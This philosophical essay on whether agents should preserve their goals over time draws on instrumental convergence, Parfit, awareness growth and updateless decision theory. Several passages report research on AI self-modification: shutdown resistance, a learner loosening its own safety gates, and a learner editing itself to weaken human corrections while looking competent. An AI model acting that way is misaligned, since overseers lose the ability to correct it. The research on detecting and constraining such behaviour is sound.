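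Suppose a collector starts out caring only about stamps, and each year a tenth of its concern moves to coins. After three years, when it gives stamps a weight of 70% and coins 30%, it learns how to edit its own goals. Any further drift would be a loss by its current goals, so it freezes them. Its first self would prefer this to continued drift, but would have frozen the weight of stamps at 100%. The collector could still restore that weight, but it would then neglect coins, which it now cares about. The argument for goal preservation therefore supports stopping the drift but not reversing it, so the first self gets only part of what it wanted.

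### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), people are instrumentally rational insofar as they adopt suitable means to their ends. Southan and colleagues call this means-rationality and contrast it with ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons.

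An ends-rational agent could drop a goal. At sixty, for example, the woman with the savings might decide that the garden had never deserved her money. But Omohundro and those who followed him wanted a conclusion that would hold for agents with almost any goal, however pointless, so they can't assume that the agent evaluates its ends and have to rely on means-rationality alone.

In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press it. The next morning she no longer cares about the wall, so she leaves it half finished.

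Marian never failed to take the means to a goal she had. On the first day she wanted the wall blue, and she painted. On the second day she didn't paint, but by then she no longer wanted the wall blue. Southan and colleagues conclude that abandoning a goal is never instrumentally irrational. They don't deny that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, and they don't predict that agents will drop their goals.

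The obvious reply is that Marian acted irrationally on the first day. When she decided not to press the button, she still wanted the wall blue, and she knew it would stay half white unless she pressed it. She had to keep the goal in order to achieve it, and she chose not to. If she had thrown away her only brush that evening, most people would agree that doing so was irrational, even though it wouldn't have affected the painting until the next day.

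Southan and colleagues call this reply the delay objection. They accept the verdict about the brush, because Marian would still have wanted the wall blue the next morning and been unable to paint it. But they make an exception when she gives up the goal itself. The failure then comes only after the goal is gone, so she never fails at anything she is trying to do.

This answer focuses on whether Marian later fails at her goal, rather than on her giving up the means to it. Throwing away the brush is irrational because she gives up something she needs for an end she has, and she does that on the first day in both cases. The exception would also excuse too much. If she swallowed a lethal pill that evening, she would have no goals the next day, so by the same reasoning she would not have failed at any. Yet taking the pill seems irrational when her goal is to get the wall painted.

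Whether Marian has reason to press the button depends on what she wants. Suppose her goal gives a value of 1 to a blue wall and 0 to any other. Pressing the button is then worth 1 and not pressing it is worth 0, so she presses it if she ranks her acts by this goal. Suppose instead that she only wants to avoid having an unfinished wall while she still cares about it. She meets that goal whether or not she presses the button, so she could accept a dollar not to press it without giving up anything she wanted.

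People do have goals of the second kind. Someone who plans to swim tomorrow may want to do so only if she still feels like it then. If all goals were like this, Southan and colleagues would be right, and any small reward could lead a rational agent to drop one. But the agents in Omohundro's argument have goals of the first kind, as do the expected-value maximisers for whom the loss to an earlier self was defined. Such an agent edits itself only if the edit ranks highest by its present goal.

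The timing problem is harder to answer if the agent drops its goal instantly. Many philosophers think that means-rationality forbids only the combination of having an end and refusing the means to it. One can avoid this combination by giving up the end, as people do when they realise how much work a doctorate would take. If Marian stopped wanting a blue wall the moment she decided to, she would never have held the goal and refused the means at the same time. In the button case she does both, because she goes on wanting the wall blue for the rest of the day after deciding not to press the button. Self-modification is usually like the button case, since an agent has to choose the edit before it takes effect.

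Even if Southan and colleagues are right about the rules of rationality, Marian's earlier self is still worse off. Not pressing the button lowers the value of her policy from 1 to 0, as measured by the goal she had on the first day.

### What other philosophers have argued

The timing argument also assumes that Marian can be irrational only if she is irrational at some particular moment. Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's view that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. A person who wants to write a book within a year can skip any single day's work without ruining the book, but if she skips every day, there will be no book. Marian might likewise have been irrational over the two days as a whole. This possibility doesn't settle whether she was, since people also change their minds over two days for good reasons.

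Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what instrumental rationality would favour if we picked an agent's desires at random. He finds a bias towards preserving them, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom had conjectured. This is weaker than Omohundro's claim about almost all systems, and many agents could still have good reason to change their desires. But it suggests that the tendency to keep one's desires isn't limited to stamp collectors.

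*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) cites both papers as pushback against the standard argument that AI systems will resist shutdown, and adds a different objection. Agents usually have several goals of different weights, and staying alive may help with one of them without helping with the whole set.

The same is true of keeping a goal. Suppose a medical student also wants to be a concert violinist, and merely wanting it distracts her from her studies. If she keeps both goals, she can expect a score of 4 on music and 3 on medicine. If she could stop wanting to play, she would expect 0 on music and 9 on medicine. She weights the two goals equally and prefers a total of 9 to a total of 7, so she drops the musical goal. She has judged the change by her present goals, as Omohundro said an agent would, and together they favoured dropping one of them. Her earlier self has no complaint, because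 it had the same two goals and would have made the same choice.

### How approved changes add up to a loss

An agent can also accept a new goal in exchange for something it values. Suppose a partner offers it something worth 5 by its own goal if it will come to care about the partner's goal as much as its own. The agent agrees. Later it is offered a deal worth −7 by its old goal and 9 by the partner's. Since it now gives each goal a weight of one half, the deal is worth 0.5 × (−7) + 0.5 × 9 = 1, and it accepts.

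| Step | By the original goal | By the goals of the agent that takes the step |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the partner's goal for a payment | +5 | +5 |
| Accepts the later deal | −7 | +1 |
| Total | −2 | |

Each self gained by its own standards, but by the goal the agent started with, the agent is 2 worse off than if it had never met the partner. The first self approved of the second, and the second approved of the deal, but the first would have given up as much as 7 to stop the deal.

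The first self may have chosen reasonably. If it thought the later deal would come up with probability *p*, adopting the partner's goal was worth 5 − 7*p* by its own goal, which is positive as long as *p* is below 5/7, or about 71%. At even odds, it would have expected to gain 1.5. If it had known that the deal was coming, it would have refused the partner's offer or asked for more than 7 in return. So an agent that foresees everything can't lose in this way, but an agent can if it takes a reasonable gamble or fails to think of the later deal.

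The loss can also depend on a small difference in the weight that the edit gives the partner's goal. The agent accepts the later deal only if that weight is above 7/16, or 43.75%. If the partner would have settled for 43%, the agent could have taken the payment, turned down the deal and finished 5 ahead. The edit it made left its first self 7 worse off than that.

The original goal counts for less with each further trade of this kind. If the agent adopts a second partner's goal at equal weight with its current mixture, the weight of its original goal falls to a quarter, and after a third partner to an eighth. It will then accept a loss of 7 by its original goal if each of the three partners' goals gains a little more than 1. Each self along the way may have made a fair trade, but it looked after the first self's interests only to the extent that it still shared the first self's goal.

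### Parfit's answer to armed robbery

Sometimes an agent's own goals give it reason to drop them temporarily. Parfit imagines that a robber breaks into his house and threatens to kill his children unless he opens a safe full of gold. The police are on their way but won't arrive in time. If he hands over the gold, the robber may kill the whole family anyway to avoid being identified. If he refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he is serious.

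In Parfit's example, a robber is threatening him to get a safe opened, and Parfit drinks a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a short time. He tells the robber that he loves his children and so would like the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks the robber to go on. Threats no longer work because Parfit doesn't respond to them as a sane person would, so the robber can't get the safe open and might as well leave. *Rational Irrationality* (2005) takes the case to show that making yourself irrational can be the most rational thing to do.

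To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the father counts any killing as a loss of 1,000 and the gold as a loss of 10. He puts the chance that the robber will kill someone at 30% if he hands over the gold, 50% if he stays sane and refuses, and 5% if he takes the drug.

- Hand over the gold: −0.3 × 1,000 − 10 = −310
- Refuse while sane: −0.5 × 1,000 = −500
- Take the drug: −0.05 × 1,000 = −50

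Judged by the goals the father has before he drinks it, the drug is the best option by 260. He is what Everitt and colleagues call a realistic agent, but their proof that such agents keep their original goals doesn't apply because his world responds to the edit. Omohundro also allowed that some exceptional systems would want to modify their utility functions.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a work on designing AI goals that accept correction, offers a test for whether a goal gives an agent an incentive to tamper with it. The test caps the value that the present goal assigns to a future in which the agent has a different goal. The cap is the value of the same future with the present goal preserved. If the cap changes which acts are best, the goal gives the agent that incentive. Here the cap would lower the value of the drug from −50 to −310, the best the father can do while sane. The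 drug would then be no better than handing over the gold, so by this test his love for his children gives him an incentive to tamper with his goals.

The plan is safe only because the drug will wear off even if the father no longer wants it to. Suppose a second dose would make the effect permanent and the bottle is still on the desk. The deranged father might happily drink it, which would be a disaster by the sane father's standards. An agent that rewrites its own goals faces the same danger, because it will usually want to keep the new goals once it has them. If it wants its old goals to return later, it has to arrange that before it makes the change.

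The philosopher David Gauthier once held that if we reasonably acquire a disposition because we expect it to make our lives go better, it is rational to act on it. Parfit (2001) rejects this in *Bombs and coconuts, or rational irrationality*. He argues that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition but irrational to act on it, as when the father begs the robber to shoot. Someone might likewise make himself ignore all threats, because people seldom threaten a man who ignores them. If he then meets someone who threatens him anyway and means it, ignoring the threat could get him killed. Parfit adds that Gauthier's rule is hard even to state, because different dispositions can be in our interests at different times. The father, for example, has good reason to be mad only until the robber leaves.

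## What if the later self has new ideas, or makes mistakes?

An agent can also abandon a plan because it has thought of something that never occurred to its earlier self, or because it has made a mistake. The proof that the two selves can't disagree covers neither case, because it assumes that the earlier self foresaw every possibility and that both selves calculate correctly.

### Possibilities the earlier self never considered

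Being unaware of a possibility is different from being uncertain about it. An agent that doesn't know how a coin will land still assigns a probability to heads and to tails, but it assigns no probability at all to a possibility it has never thought of, so it leaves that possibility out when it calculates the value of a plan.

Philosophers call the discovery of new possibilities awareness growth. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, illustrate it with parenthood. New parents may discover a kind of tiredness they didn't know existed, in which they can still function reasonably well. They may also discover that their enjoyment of other people's company depends on how sociable their child is, which they had never considered. The first discovery adds a new possibility, while the second divides possibilities they already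 knew about into more specific ones.

An agent can know that its list is incomplete without knowing what is missing. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that it add a "catch-all", an event that stands for everything it hasn't thought of. To value an outcome it can't yet describe, it should ask how a future self would value that outcome, provided that this self is more aware and hasn't changed for the worse in some other way. If the agent expects its probabilities for the events on its list to stay the same, the value of an act *f* when event *E* occurs is

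$$v(f(E))=\sum_i P(v_i^+)\,v_i^+(f(E))$$

where each *v*ᵢ⁺ is one way in which the more aware self might value things. Suppose a woman is thinking of spending a winter at an Antarctic base. She thinks it 70% likely that her more aware self would value the parts she can't foresee at 10, and 30% likely that it would value them at −20. She should then value them at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

An earlier self that reasons this way can approve in advance of changes it can't yet describe, but not every agent can do so. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) contrasts two agents trying to learn what causes what. One is certain that the truth is among the models she is considering, even if surprises have already made her abandon her beliefs several times. The other knows that she may be missing some models, though she can't say which. The first agent would have to regard a later self that adopted a model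 from outside her list as mistaken.

When a new possibility does turn up, the agent has to give it a probability. Conditioning can't provide one, because it only moves probability among possibilities the agent already had. Under a popular rule called reverse Bayesianism, the agent keeps the ratios between its old probabilities the same. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, rejects this rule. He imagines someone who knows nothing about Jan's politics and gives a probability of 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative. She then learns of the distinction between ordoliberals and classical liberals. She might reasonably give each of the four positions 1/4, because that is how she would have started if she had known about all four. She would then think Jan twice as likely to be a liberal as a conservative, but under reverse Bayesianism those two probabilities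 would have to stay equal.

Pettigrew then takes six arguments for conditioning on new evidence and applies them to awareness growth. They all support the same rule for evidence, but they support three different rules for awareness growth, one of which allows any new probabilities. He concludes that an agent's old probabilities constrain its response to a new idea much less than its response to new evidence. If he is right, the earlier self often has no basis for saying that its successor has given the new idea the wrong probability.

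### Alice plays Chicken

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask what an updateless agent should do when its awareness grows. Their main example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or "dare" (drive straight on). Alice's opponent moves first, but he can perfectly predict her response. She gets 0 if he swerves and she dares, −1 if he dares and she swerves, and −10 if they both dare and crash. He will dare if he predicts that she would swerve in response, and swerve if he predicts that she would dare. Alice therefore plans to dare whatever he does, since she values that plan at 0 and a plan to swerve if he dares at −1.

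Then he dares, which Alice didn't think could happen. This makes her consider a kind of opponent she had never thought of, one who dares no matter what he predicts. Macé and colleagues call this opponent crazy, though in more realistic bargaining he might be committed to a principle of fairness that Alice hasn't heard of.

A closed-minded updateless agent would ignore the new idea and keep to its plan. An open-minded one works out what prior it should have had if it had known about every possibility it knows about now. It then switches to the plan that is best under that prior among those consistent with its past actions. If Alice's new prior gives the crazy opponent a probability of *p*, always daring is worth −10*p* and swerving when he dares is worth −1, so she should change her plan if *p* is above 1/10. With *p* at 1/2, the values are as follows.

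| Alice's plan | Value by her old prior | Value by her revised prior |
|---|---|---|
| Dare whatever he does | 0 | −5 |
| Swerve if he dares | −1 | −1 |

The change raises expected value by 4 under the revised prior and lowers it by 1 under the old one. The earlier Alice would have given up as much as 1 to prevent it, but only because she left out the crash when she valued always daring at 0.

Alice gets 1/2 if she divides her probability equally between the two kinds of opponent. Macé and colleagues admit this is unrealistic, and suggest she might instead consider how evolution could have shaped the people she plays against. Reverse Bayesianism wouldn't help her, because it doesn't determine how much probability a new possibility should get.

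Suppose she settles on 1/20. Always daring is then worth −0.5, so she sticks to her plan even though he is already driving straight at her. A normal opponent would have foreseen that she would dare and would have swerved, so she is bound to crash. An updateful agent would swerve, because swerving gets −1 and crashing gets −10. Open-minded agents revise their prior when they think of something new, but they still don't condition it on what they have seen.

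An agent can't always keep to its old plan. Macé and colleagues point out that Alice might discover a rule that forbids the move she had planned, which would leave a closed-minded agent with no instructions to follow. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) covers the opposite case, in which a player starts out unaware of some of her own possible actions and so can form only a partial strategy in advance.

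### An opponent who plants the idea

A normal opponent can exploit Alice's open mind. If he knows that daring will make her think of crazy opponents and then swerve, he dares. She gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0.

She can't avoid this by swerving only for crazy opponents, because both kinds now dare and she can't tell them apart. If she dares, she gets 0 against the normal opponent, who foresees it, but −10 against the crazy one. If she swerves, she gets −1 against either. At even odds, swerving saves her 9 half the time and costs her 1 half the time, which gives the gain of 4. Whenever *p* is above 1/10, swerving is the best plan by her revised prior, but a normal opponent can exploit it. Daring is the only plan he can't exploit, and it is worse by that prior, so no general rule can guarantee a plan that is both best by her revised prior and safe from exploitation.

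Macé and colleagues describe a rule for each aim. The first always follows the revised prior. The second also follows it, unless doing so would let an opponent profit from making the agent aware of something, in which case it keeps to the original plan. They prefer the first rule because they think the second puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation.

Alice loses 1 to a normal opponent because crazy opponents are likely enough to be worth guarding against, and it doesn't matter when she first thought of them. If she had known about them from the start, with the same prior, she would have planned to swerve, and a normal opponent would have exploited that plan too. This is the reply to the objection that she ends up no better off than anyone known to give in to threats.

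This defence assumes that she gives the new idea the same probability wherever it came from. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) notes that an opponent may make someone aware of new possibilities for strategic reasons, and that the beliefs she then forms may not fit the opponent's incentives. For example, a warranty seller has reason to mention gearbox failures however rare they are, so hearing about them from him tells a buyer that gearboxes can fail but isn't much evidence that they often do.

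An open-minded agent might also want to close its mind. Macé and colleagues think it would do so only if staying open takes more computation, if it might otherwise adopt beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or if others treat closed-minded agents differently. For example, other agents may find a fixed plan easier to simulate and so be more likely to take it seriously.

### Committing early or learning more

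If others respond to commitments, an agent has a reason to commit before it has thought much. In Chicken, for example, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warns that agents who choose by consequences will want to commit as soon as possible, and that committing too soon can be disastrous.

Suppose two drivers can each lock their steering now, and each thinks there is a 5% chance that the other is doing the same. With Alice's payoffs, locking is worth 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5. Waiting lets the other driver lock first, which is worth −1. So both lock, and both lose 10. With another minute's thought, either might have realised that the other was reasoning the same way.

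Thinking for longer can also leave an agent worse off. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin, and asks for the $100 if the digit is even. An agent that works out the digit and acts on what it knows will refuse to pay if the digit is even, so it loses a deal it valued at $450 beforehand. It therefore has a reason not to work out the digit, even though knowing it might be useful for something else.

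If an agent learns everything and then decides which facts to use based on what it learned, a predictor can respond to that decision too, and the agent loses the benefit of not knowing the facts. If the decision doesn't depend on the facts, the agent has in effect committed itself to ignoring some of them. An agent that might learn three facts has eight such commitments to choose from, ranging from ignoring none of them to ignoring all three, and it has to choose before it learns what the facts are.

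### Which past self should the agent consult?

A version of updateless decision theory called UDT 1.01 tries to get some of both benefits. It doesn't rely on one prior for everything. It judges different effects of an act by the beliefs of different selves:

- For effects on the future, the agent uses its present beliefs.
- For effects on the past, such as what a predictor did because she foresaw the act, it uses the beliefs of the past self that took itself to be affected by the choice.
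- For effects in branches that the agent isn't in, it uses the beliefs of the latest self that didn't yet know which branch it would end up in.

In the original mugging, paying benefits the agent in the branch where the coin lands tails, so the agent consults the self that existed just before the toss. A later self has already seen heads and no longer cares about tails. A much earlier self would have known less about everything else and would have preferred to wait until it knew more before deciding.

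An agent usually does better by waiting. Let *V*₁(*a*) be the value that the later self will give to act *a*, and let *E*₀ be the earlier self's expectation. Then

$$E_0\big[\max_a V_1(a)\big]\ \ge\ \max_a E_0\big[V_1(a)\big]$$

Suppose one of two roads is closed, with even odds, and the agent will find out which tomorrow. Taking the open road is worth 10 and taking the closed one is worth nothing, so choosing today is worth 5 on average, while choosing tomorrow is worth 10. The later self can also respond to things the earlier self could not have planned for.

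This argument for waiting fails if the earlier self can foresee that its successor will misjudge the options. It also fails if an opponent can see a commitment made today but isn't clever enough to predict tomorrow's choice. UDT 1.01 corrects for errors that the past self expected its successor to make. The theory also treats past selves' wishes as considerations to weigh, so an unexpectedly large effect on the future can override them. For example, a promise that was worth keeping to save a life doesn't have to be kept if the whole world turns out to be at stake.

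### Demski's case for revising the prior

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argues that an updateless agent with a fixed prior may never learn what it needs to know. An agent that doesn't know what kind of world it lives in needs a broad prior, which will include some very strange worlds. Demski imagines one called Lizard World, run by lizards who reward anyone whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings everywhere else. As with the rival predictor in the coin game, an agent whose prior makes Lizard World likely enough will refuse muggings on Earth, even once it is obvious that the agent lives on Earth.

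Demski calls one remedy Eventual Learning. The agent still chooses policies using an old prior, but it keeps replacing that prior with a more recent one, so it eventually takes account of each fact it has learned. For example, in week *t* it might use the probabilities it held in week *t*/2. In week 10 it sees a coin land heads, and a predictor starts asking for $100 every week because of that one toss. The agent pays from week 10 to week 19 and stops in week 20, because its beliefs from week 10 include the result. If another predictor tosses a new coin in week 20, the agent will pay her until week 40. It therefore keeps some of the advantages of being updateless without paying forever. Demski doesn't claim that every rational agent must work like this.

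Several readers of the post said they would happily keep paying for the single toss. Demski conceded that the repeated mugging probably convinces only people who already agree with him, and thought Lizard World made the point better. Another reader replied that for every world that rewards refusal there may be one that punishes it. Demski accepted that he had overstated how often strange worlds would determine the agent's choices, but he doubted they would all cancel out.

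Demski's main argument is about where the prior comes from. Suppose we want to give an updateless AI our own prior, and have narrowed it down to two candidates. We can't tell which is right, but the AI could work it out. If we make it act forever on an even mixture of the two, and the wrong one is bad enough, the outcome could be catastrophic by the standards of the right one. We would rather the AI find out which prior is ours and use it. Demski thinks we are in a similar position, because we are still working out which prior we should have.

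One of Demski's readers objected that an ordinary updateless agent can already learn such things, since its policy assigns different acts to different observations. Demski replied with an example about values. An AI thinks it equally likely that rainbows are valuable or that puppies are, and it will find out which is true. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are the valuable ones. Filling it with puppies is worth only 90 if puppies are, because they are harder to produce. Filling it with the wrong one is worth nothing.

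| The AI's policy | If each hypothesis values only what happens in its own world | If each hypothesis values what happens in both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Find out, then make the right one | 95 | 95 |

In the middle column, the AI does best by learning what is valuable. In the right-hand column, under the rainbow hypothesis, rainbows would matter even in the world where puppies are the valuable thing, and the same holds for puppies under the puppy hypothesis. Always making rainbows is then worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100. The AI makes rainbows even after discovering that puppies are what matters.

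Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbours". The reader wasn't sure they made sense. Demski thinks they can, but his argument doesn't require them to. A broad prior contains a lot of nonsense, and he thinks an agent will find it hard to rule it out without learning.

### Small mistakes that add up

Alice changes her plan because the old one left something out, but an agent can also change its plan because it has reasoned badly. Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts with the best policy never changes it to one that is worse by its original goals, but they assumed the agent always chooses perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) asked what happens if the agent sometimes makes mistakes.

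They call an agent an ε-optimiser if its choice falls short of the best one by at most ε in expected discounted value. They keep Everitt and colleagues' model, in which each step of delay multiplies value by γ. If an ε-optimiser can rewrite itself, the value it can expect to lose from step *t* onwards, counted as it stands at step *t*, may be as high as about

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

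This is because a loss of δ at step *t* counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ when the agent makes its first choice. That choice may fall short of optimal by ε, so it can allow a later loss of up to ε/γᵗ⁻¹. The other term, 1/(1 − γ), is the most the agent can lose.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, so the most the agent can get is 10. The possible loss is 0.1 at step 1, 0.26 at step 10 and 2.1 at step 30, and by step 45 it is the full 10. Tětek and colleagues show how this could happen with a chain of successors. At each of the first 44 steps, the agent does the right thing and hands over to a slightly different version of itself. Every version after that always does the wrong thing. If the agent couldn't rewrite itself and stayed an ε-optimiser in every situation, it would never fall more than 0.1 short of the best it could do from that point.

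The collapse hardly matters to the first self, though. Discounted back to step 1, the loss is 0.097, which is just within the error that the agent's first choice allows. It is a disaster only for someone who cares about step 45 for its own sake. Tětek and colleagues take it seriously because designers who care about the long run may still give an agent a discount rate simply to make its calculations manageable.

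Other kinds of error don't grow this way. If an agent optimises perfectly but its goal is off by up to 0.01 at each step, it can lose at most 0.2 at any time when γ is 0.9. The limit is the same at step 45 as at step 1, because the agent won't make an edit that is worse by its own slightly wrong goal. Tětek and colleagues found the same for agents with slightly wrong beliefs or too much impatience. They describe the worst case and don't claim that every agent with small flaws in its reasoning will decline like this.

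### Telling insight from error

To the later self, a real insight and a mistake can look the same, because in both cases it seems to have noticed something the earlier self missed. Steele and Stefánsson advised deferring only to a future self that is more aware and otherwise no worse. That is sensible for an earlier self looking ahead, but a later self that has become worse may be unable to tell that it has. Tětek and colleagues similarly say of their own model that telling an agent how large its errors can be wouldn't necessarily help, because the agent would make errors of the same size when it reasoned about them.

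One partial test is to explain the new idea to a stored copy of the earlier self. If someone had told the earlier Alice about opponents who always dare, and she agreed that she had an even chance of facing one, she could have worked out that her plan was worth −5. If the later Alice had changed her plan because of an arithmetic mistake, the copy could point it out. But the copy may share her weaknesses, so a bad argument that persuaded one might persuade the other. They might also disagree about how likely it is that an opponent always dares, and if Pettigrew is right, neither has to be mistaken.

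An agent can also test proposed changes against evidence that played no part in suggesting them. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study learners that rewrite themselves to score better on a limited set of data. One of their examples is a learner that sorts numbers into two classes by the sign of a polynomial, and raises the degree whenever this improves its score. Given 20 labelled numbers, a polynomial of degree 19 can match any labels, even random ones, so a perfect score is no evidence that the learner will classify the next number correctly.

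Wang and colleagues' central theorem uses VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. For the polynomials, it is one more than the highest degree allowed. They proved that a self-modifying learner keeps a guarantee of being able to learn, whatever process generates its data, if and only if there is a finite limit on the VC dimension of all the predictors it could reach by editing itself, taken together. Without a limit, a series of edits that each look like an improvement can destroy the guarantee. They showed this for learners whose utility directly rewards extra capacity, and note that other learners can also lose the guarantee if their capacity can grow without limit.

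They propose requiring every edit to pass two "gates". The edit must improve the learner's score on separate validation data by a set margin, and the new predictor must belong to a family of limited VC dimension that was fixed in advance. With high probability, every edit that passes both then lowers the true error rate by at least τ. If a learner starts with an error rate of 30%, the best predictor in the family has a rate of 10%, and τ is two percentage points, the learner can make at most ten such edits.

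The gates protect the learner only if it can't edit them. A learner optimizing for a higher score may have a reason to loosen the gate that blocks its next edit, and a second gate protecting the first would also need protection. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem, but they suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside the learner, or requiring any edit to a gate to preserve the same limit.

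In a position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), the same three researchers discuss edits that make later mistakes harder to correct. They imagine a learner that responds both to rewards for its work and to corrections from people. Corrections sometimes lower its reward, so it edits itself to give them less weight. If each edit halves that weight, after five edits a correction has 1/32 of its original effect. The learner may still do its job as well as before. In a small simulation, the researchers found that visible competence could stay almost the same while corrections lost their effect. They therefore recommend testing both how well a learner performs and how much it still responds to correction after each edit.

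Tests on separate data work best for tasks that repeat. Wang and colleagues prove their guarantees by assuming that every example comes independently from one unchanging source. Alice will face a single driver once, and his choice depends on what he predicts about her, so she has no such data for testing her new idea.

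## Should the later self keep to what the earlier self wanted?

In each of these conflicts, the later self has a reason of its own to abandon the earlier plan. Several philosophers think it should sometimes carry out the plan anyway, even when nothing forces it to.

### Plans worth adopting

Edward McClennen defended a view of this kind, which he called resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and then follows it, even at points where it would have chosen differently without a plan. He argued for this on practical grounds. An agent that can't rely on itself has to settle for a worse plan or spend resources on binding itself, while a resolute agent gets the best plan without that expense. A resolute traveller, for example, gets his ride out of the desert without paying anyone to remove his power to edit himself.

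But these benefits come from being resolute, which gives the traveller a reason to become resolute while he is still in the desert. Once he is in town, he has already had the benefit, so a critic can agree that resolute people do better and still deny that this gives the traveller any reason to hand over the money.

David Gauthier, whose earlier view of dispositions Parfit rejected, gave a narrower argument in "Assure and Threaten" (1994). He held that an agent should carry out a plan that was worth adopting as long as it still expects to do better by continuing than if it had never adopted the plan. The traveller's plan to pay still meets this condition once he reaches town. If his life is valued at $1,000,000, paying leaves him with $999,000. Without the plan he would probably still be in the desert, with an expected value of $100,000. So on Gauthier's view he should pay, even though keeping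 the money would now leave him better off.

By the same test, the agent should abandon its plan in counterfactual mugging. Once the coin has landed heads, continuing with the plan costs $100, and an agent that never had the plan would have lost nothing. Similarly, if Bob steals in spite of Alice's threat, chasing him leaves her worse off than if she had never threatened him, so she should let him go. Gauthier's view therefore supports keeping to a plan only when the later self has gained from it. This makes the view easier to accept, but also less useful to the earlier self. A predictor who knows that the agent reasons this way will pay it nothing on tails, and Bob won't fear Alice's threat if he knows that she reasons this way.

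The test does help with present bias. In the three choices between 6 now and 10 later, the time-1 self values waiting every time at 15 and having no plan at 12. It should therefore wait, even though taking the 6 once and waiting afterwards would be worth 16 to it. Even the time-3 self gains from the plan, because it receives the 10 that the self before it waited for.

### Acting on one's first beliefs

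McClennen's and Gauthier's rules apply only to an agent that made a plan. Meacham describes a rule that doesn't require one, now known as cohesive decision theory (he first called it committal decision theory). The agent does whatever it would have bound itself to do at the start, if it had been able to. It ranks policies by *V*₀, the earlier self's value from the hitchhiker case, but with time 0 moved back to the agent's beginning, so the ranking depends on its initial probabilities and goals. The rule has a causal and an evidential version. The agent needs no willpower or foresight, and it need not have thought about the problem before.

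Like an updateless agent, it pays in the mugging. It also takes one box in Newcomb's problem, as Isaacs and Levinstein note. The causal version can take one box even after the prediction has been made because, judged from the agent's first beliefs, its policy was still a cause of what the predictor did. But if the predictor made her prediction before the agent had any beliefs, the causal version takes both boxes.

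People often ask Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial beliefs instead of its current ones. He thinks this objection is hard to state without begging the question. If "reasonable" means maximising expected value by one's current beliefs, the objector has assumed the standard theory. An agent that follows the cohesive rule still responds to what it learns, as an updateless agent does. He thinks we should judge the rule by whether its recommendations seem right.

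Some later selves don't keep to what the earlier self wanted. Meacham mentions an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Suppose an evening there without drinking is worth 10 to her, staying at home is worth 5, and drinking is worth −50. The cohesive rule picks the best policy on the assumption that she will follow it. The best policy is to go and not drink, so under this rule she goes. But if she is 80% likely to drink once she is there, going has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 50 = −38, which is worse than staying at home.

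The first version also holds an agent to its first goals. Meacham gives a second version that uses the agent's current goals and its best estimate of its initial beliefs, so it applies only to conflicts over beliefs. Under the first version, the woman who resolved to leave her savings to a botanical garden may have to keep that resolution at sixty, or follow whatever she wanted even earlier. Under the second, she can buy the boat, but she would still pay the predictor in the mugging.

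### Loyalty to a past self

Elias Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, proposes that we stop trying to show that such choices are rational. He would leave questions of rationality to decision theory and use a separate "commitment theory" to work out when to make our future selves choose irrationally. The central idea is a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made this commitment pays the driver out of loyalty to a past self, much as people get up early because they told themselves the night before that they would.

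Schmied calls making this commitment tautologically good, which is true for predictions made after it. But a causal agent gains nothing by extending the commitment to earlier predictions, as the 6am predictor example showed. Schmied replies that nobody has been predicting ordinary people closely enough for this to matter. That seems right about people, but it wouldn't be true of a program whose code others have already read.

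Wei Dai objected in the comments that we shouldn't give up the word "rational" so easily, since there may be a better account on which we should always do what is rational. Schmied partly agrees and doesn't think the new framing ultimately works.

It is also unclear how this loyalty benefits the past self. When two people cooperate, each usually helps the other. The desert self got its ride because the driver foresaw payment, and that self no longer exists by the time the agent reaches the cash machine. If the agent unexpectedly kept the money, its past self would be no worse off in any way it could have noticed. Loyalty might still matter, as it does when people keep promises to the dead, but then it is a value that only some agents have.

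### The Bomb case

All of these views except Gauthier's have trouble with Bomb, the case on which the glitter case is based, from the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You see a live bomb in the left of two boxes, and taking the right box costs $100 instead of a few hours of cleaning. As before, the predictor put the bomb there if she foresaw that you would take the right box, and she errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She made her prediction by running a simulation of you and is now long dead. You are alone in the universe, so your choice can't affect your reputation.

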